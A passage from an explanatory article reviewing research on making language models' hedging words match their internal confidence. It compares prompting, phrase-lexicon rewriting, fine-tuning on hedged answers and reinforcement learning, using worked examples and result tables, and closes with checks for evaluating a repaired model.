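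It's less clear that the prompts improved the match between words and confidence. A model that sounded half sure in every answer would score 0.75, the highest score in the table. In Liu and Cohan's test, such a prompt reduced the spread between hedges, as described earlier, and made each hedge a slightly worse guide to internal confidence on new questions from the same task. We would expect both results if the prompt made the models hedge more without making them choose their hedges better.

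The gains are also uneven across models and tasks. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, gave the prompts to newer models. GPT-5 averaged 0.61 over ten tasks, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.54 to 0.63, but most of that came from one set of science questions, where its score rose from 0.07 to 0.70. Its average on the other nine tasks rose from 0.59 to 0.62, and its score fell on two of them.

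The same kind of prompt doesn't seem to make reasoning models more faithful to their internal confidence. When Gani and colleagues tried it, accuracy rose, but the faithfulness of the written reasoning hardly changed on any of their three measures of internal confidence. They again scored the reasoning and not the final answer.

### Rewriting with a phrase lexicon

A developer who can't rely on the model to choose its own hedges can add them afterwards. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this by estimating the confidence in an answer, correcting the estimate with questions whose answers are known, and looking up phrases that express the corrected value. Suppose the question is who directed a little-known film:

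1. Ask the model 20 times and group the replies by meaning. Twelve of them name Jane Moss, an invented director, so keep one of those.
2. Turn the group sizes into a beta distribution, the kind of curve introduced earlier for "maybe". Twelve replies in the largest group and eight outside it give Beta(12, 8), with a mean of 0.60. The sum of the two parameters, 20, determines how narrow the curve is.
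3. Correct the mean with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *w* and *b*, to the known answers:

$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w\cdot\text{logit}(\mu) + b\big)$$

Here logit is the log-odds, and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −1.02, a mean of 0.60 becomes 0.35. Keeping the sum of the two Beta parameters at 20 gives Beta(7, 13).

4. Find the five phrases in the lexicon whose curves are closest to this one.
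5. Give the reply and the five phrases to a language model, which might write, "Jane Moss may have directed it, but that's doubtful."

To build the lexicon, Yeh and colleagues collected hedging phrases from three leading models and had gpt-oss-20b, the rewriting model, work each phrase into statements that nobody can check. Three small models then rated how sure each statement sounded, and the ratings for each phrase formed a curve. The search picks the 30 phrases with the closest averages, then ranks them by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the area under one curve would have to move to produce the other.

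Yeh and colleagues call one of their measures "faithfulness", but it concerns accuracy and has nothing to do with sampled agreement. It measures how much a reader's belief would change on learning whether the answer was right. They add 1 to the curve's first parameter if the answer is right, or to its second if it is wrong, and calculate

$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\cdot\text{KL}(\text{updated curve}\,\|\,\text{original curve})$$

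where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two curves are. For Beta(12, 8) the result is 0.73 if the answer is wrong and 0.33 if it is right. For Beta(7, 13) it is 0.26 and 0.90. If 35% of such answers are right, the correction lowers the average surprise from 0.59 to 0.49.

#### Results

The team tested five open models on exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They fitted the correction on 30% of each set and rewrote the answers to the rest. With confidence estimated from groups of replies, as in the example, the calibration error of the wording fell by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA. When they fitted the correction on one set and applied it to another, the error still fell by 30% to 62%.

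Without the lexicon, the rewriting model saw the corrected curve but had to choose its own phrases, and its wording followed the curve less closely and was less well calibrated. Simply telling the original model to hedge did worse than the full method on every measure.

The same three small models rated both the lexicon phrases and the rewritten answers, which weakens the evaluation. Yeh and colleagues checked these raters against Tao and colleagues' human ratings, but the improvement may still be smaller for human readers. The most effective version also needs 20 replies for every answer. Rewriting doesn't change the model, so a user who asks for a percentage afterwards may still get 95%.

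### Training on hedged answers

A developer with access to the weights can train the model to choose suitable hedges itself. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method from Eikema and colleagues, builds the training examples from the model's own answers. It doesn't need the correct answers, because the hedges only have to match how often the model's sampled answers agree.

The team sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and compared every answer with the other nine. Suppose six answers name Moss as the director, three name Hill and one names Grant. An answer naming Moss agrees with five of the other nine (0.56), which is "likely" in the nine-phrase table described earlier. An answer naming Hill agrees with two of nine (0.22, "unlikely"), and the one naming Grant agrees with none ("impossible"). The team then added these hedges to the answers, either by having a language model work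 them into the sentence or by appending a fixed phrase such as "It is likely." All ten answers went into the training data, so the model should learn to name each director as often as before, but with a hedge.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to hedge | Trained, hedge woven in | Trained, hedge appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
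| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

These are faithfulness scores on PopQA. With hedges woven into their answers, both OLMo models scored above 0.75, the score for always using half-sure wording, while Tülu did not. OLMo 2 13B scored almost as high on two other sets of trivia-style questions (0.76 and 0.77). A different list of nine phrases gave 0.80, so the result doesn't depend on the particular hedges.

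The training slightly lowered accuracy. With hedges woven into its answers, OLMo 2 13B fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA, compared with the model before training under a plain prompt. That model did better when told to hedge, which may make the hedging prompt the fairer baseline. Against it, the losses are 3.0, 6.6 and 3.5 points. The mix of different answers the model gave to each question hardly changed.

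The trained model's hedges can be strange. On PopQA, 34% of its answers included "impossible" and another 20% included "almost impossible". In one sampled answer, the model wrote that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell had directed the film in question. This hedge matches the model's low agreement, so it scores well, but a reader would take it as a denial rather than a weak guess. "I don't know, but one guess is Roger Michell" would be clearer.

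#### Words against a numeric version

Eikema and colleagues also trained a version of OLMo 2 13B that gives its confidence as a number. It scored 0.81 on PopQA and 0.78 on each of the other two sets, compared with 0.78, 0.76 and 0.77 for woven-in hedges. They conclude that neither form is much harder to learn than the other.

That may be right, but the model doesn't write these numbers. An extra layer computes them from the network's activations, so they aren't stated numbers in the sense used here. They also stay near the middle of the scale, with 80% between 0.2 and 0.7 and fewer than 1% above 0.7, which is a safe way to raise the faithfulness score. Because the hedges and the numbers came from separately trained models, the experiment can't show whether training a model's words would also change the number it states.

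### Training the stated numbers first

Liu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model to follow each sentence with a number that matches how often its sampled answers agree with that sentence. Another language model then replaces each number with a hedge based on it. Because this rewriting is separate from the training, a developer can change the style for a different audience without retraining the model.

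In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score here rewards confidence that matches both the agreement among sampled answers and the model's accuracy, as well as correct answers and the right format.

The new element is a further question to the model about each candidate: what share of its numbers are close to its internal confidence? Training then compares this prediction with the true share:

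$$Z = 1 - (\text{predicted share} - \text{true share})^2$$

If a candidate's numbers match better than the group's average, training multiplies its lead on this part of the score by 1 + *Z*, which is slightly larger when the model accurately predicts what share of the candidate's numbers are close. For example, if three of its four numbers are close, the true share is 0.75. A prediction of 0.75 doubles the lead, and a prediction of 0.25 multiplies it by 1.75.

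The team trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten tasks, including maths, science exams and spotting made-up claims. The table gives averages over the ten tasks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, score | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, score | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Metacognitive prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
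| Reinforcement learning without the extra question | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with it | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same answers, numbers rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The rewritten hedges scored about as well as the numbers, so the conversion lost little. Human judges also preferred them to the hedges from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning about 96% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and variety. The extra question mattered most for Qwen. Without it, the model scored 0.75 on its training task but 0.20 on spotting made-up claims.

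Liu and colleagues write that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning works mainly on questions like those it trains on, but their figures fit this poorly. After the training, Llama scored between 0.63 and 0.70 on all ten tasks, and Qwen did worse on obscure facts than on most other tasks. The method's weaknesses in this test were its moderate scores and a 17-point loss of accuracy in Qwen.

The size of the improvement for Llama is also uncertain. The study uses the same revised faithfulness formula as Gani and colleagues, but its ten scores for untrained Llama are identical to those in *MetaFaith*, which used the original formula. If the study copied those scores, its table compares two different scales. The PopQA results are stronger evidence, because the trained models' words matched their confidence about equally well at every level of confidence. A model that always used the same hedge would do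 well only near one level.

### A training attempt that failed

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* is useful because its author, Cacioli, published the plan before running the experiment and then reported that it had failed. Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question, to state numbers that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

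The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli counted the correct answers to each question and turned the count into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the paper's title, this target differs from sampled agreement, since ten identical wrong answers have an agreement of 1.0 but a target of 5%. The method therefore teaches the model to predict its accuracy, and it needs an answer key.

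The plan was to keep only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false statements. This left 1,107 examples, nearly all with high targets, so the model could do well in training by writing a high number every time. After training, the AUROC of its numbers had fallen from 0.55 to 0.51, and its accuracy on new trivia questions from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the rules Cacioli had set in advance, the project should have stopped there.

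Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which added hundreds of examples with a 5% target. The AUROC rose to 0.77, better than the 0.70 from the token probabilities at the start of the answer. In a control that assigned the same targets to questions at random, the AUROC stayed at 0.50, so the model must have learned something about which questions it gets right.

The fix came after the results were known, and it did not solve the calibration problem. After training, the model gave 5% or 95% confidence for nearly every answer. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22% of the time. The expected calibration error was about 0.18, down from roughly 0.4 before. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would make the stated confidence match the accuracy, but would still leave only two levels of confidence.

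Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost exactly as much as with the filter, so training on wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop. On exam questions, the trained model appeared to improve from 54% to 77%, but this gain is hard to interpret because the model also answered in a different format, which needed its own scoring program.

### Sampled agreement or accuracy

These remedies have different targets, and the choice between them matters whenever a model's agreement and accuracy differ. The earlier answer "Jane Moss" has a sampled agreement of 0.60, but answers like it are right 35% of the time. The table compares calling it "likely" with calling it "somewhat doubtful". The value for "likely" comes from the pooled human surveys, and the value for "somewhat doubtful" is the midpoint of its range in the nine-phrase table.

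| Wording | Reader's estimate | Gap to sampled agreement (0.60) | Gap to accuracy (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 0.655 | 0.055 | 0.305 |
| "Somewhat doubtful" | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |

"Likely" reflects the model's internal confidence but misleads the reader. Someone who acts on every answer that seems more likely right than wrong would act on all of these answers and be wrong about 65 times in 100. "Somewhat doubtful" would lead the same person to check first, but it doesn't convey that the model gives this answer more often than any other.

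Yona and colleagues argue for matching a model's stated confidence to the agreement among its sampled answers, because a model can in principle detect its own uncertainty even when it can't identify which of its answers are wrong. In the studies they review, confidence signals mostly have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Even at 0.85, a model like the earlier simulated one would have to withhold about 28% of its right answers to reach a 5% error rate, and the loss would become negligible only above an AUROC of 0.95. Yona and colleagues accept that confident mistakes will remain and that only better knowledge can remove them.

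Eikema and colleagues add that training for accuracy can replace the model's original beliefs with new ones, and that this training needs answers marked right or wrong. They prefer to leave correctness to the model's main training and use hedges only to express the uncertainty that remains. They acknowledge that a model that faithfully expresses its uncertainty can still mislead people if it is misinformed.

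The case for accuracy is that readers take "likely" as a comment on the subject, here the film, and not on the model. But a correction fitted to one kind of question can be wrong for another. Suppose the model knows more about chemistry, and its chemistry answers with an agreement of 0.60 are right 80% of the time. The correction from the film questions would label them "somewhat doubtful" and make the wording worse. Yeh and colleagues saw corrections carry over between sets, but they say this requires the model to be miscalibrated in the same direction on both.

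Aiming for accuracy can also lower the faithfulness score. When Liu and colleagues combined a prompt designed to improve calibration with an instruction to hedge, faithfulness scores fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.17 and 0.29. The scoring formula may explain part of the drop. If a model's answers cover all ten confidence ranges, any constant level of hedging scores at least 0.5, so scores this low suggest that some ranges were empty or that the model hedged more when it was more confident.

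Accuracy seems the better target for a product that answers one kind of question and has a marked test set, because the correction will be used on the same kind of question it was fitted to. Agreement between words and numbers is more practical for a general chatbot, but the wording should then make its meaning clear. For example, "I get different answers when I try this again" is true of the Moss answer and doesn't suggest that the answer is probably right.

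Training can also narrow the conflict by changing how often the model's sampled answers agree. After the reinforcement learning described above, the Brier score between sampled agreement and correctness improved from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama and from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen. If the model gave the Moss answer only 35% of the time, one hedge would satisfy both targets.

### Checks for a repaired model

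A higher score on the training task is weak evidence of a repair, because each of these methods can raise it in undesirable ways. Four checks catch the most common problems:

1. **New tasks.** The test should include other subjects and other formats, with a score for each. An average can hide a failure like Qwen's 0.20 on made-up claims. If the target is accuracy, the test also needs a subject on which the model was underconfident before the repair.
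2. **Other prompts.** Users won't phrase their questions as the training data did. The test should vary the wording and system prompt, and should ask for the stated number in a separate conversation to see whether it has moved with the words. *MetaFaith* repeated each test with up to 20 versions of its prompt, and the average scores hardly varied.
3. **Unchanged accuracy.** The repaired model should answer the same questions as the original, with refusals counted separately. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen questions instead of their selected ones, its faithfulness score still reached 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.
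4. **No single safe hedge.** A model should beat the best score that one fixed hedge could earn. If its internal confidence runs evenly from *a* to *b*, a hedge at the midpoint is off by (*b* − *a*)/4 on average, so the score to beat is

$$1 - \frac{b-a}{4}$$

The baseline score is 0.75 for a model that uses the whole confidence scale but 0.90 for one whose confidence runs only from 0.6 to 1, so a score of 0.84 could be good or poor depending on the range. The rank correlation between words and internal confidence is a simple second test.
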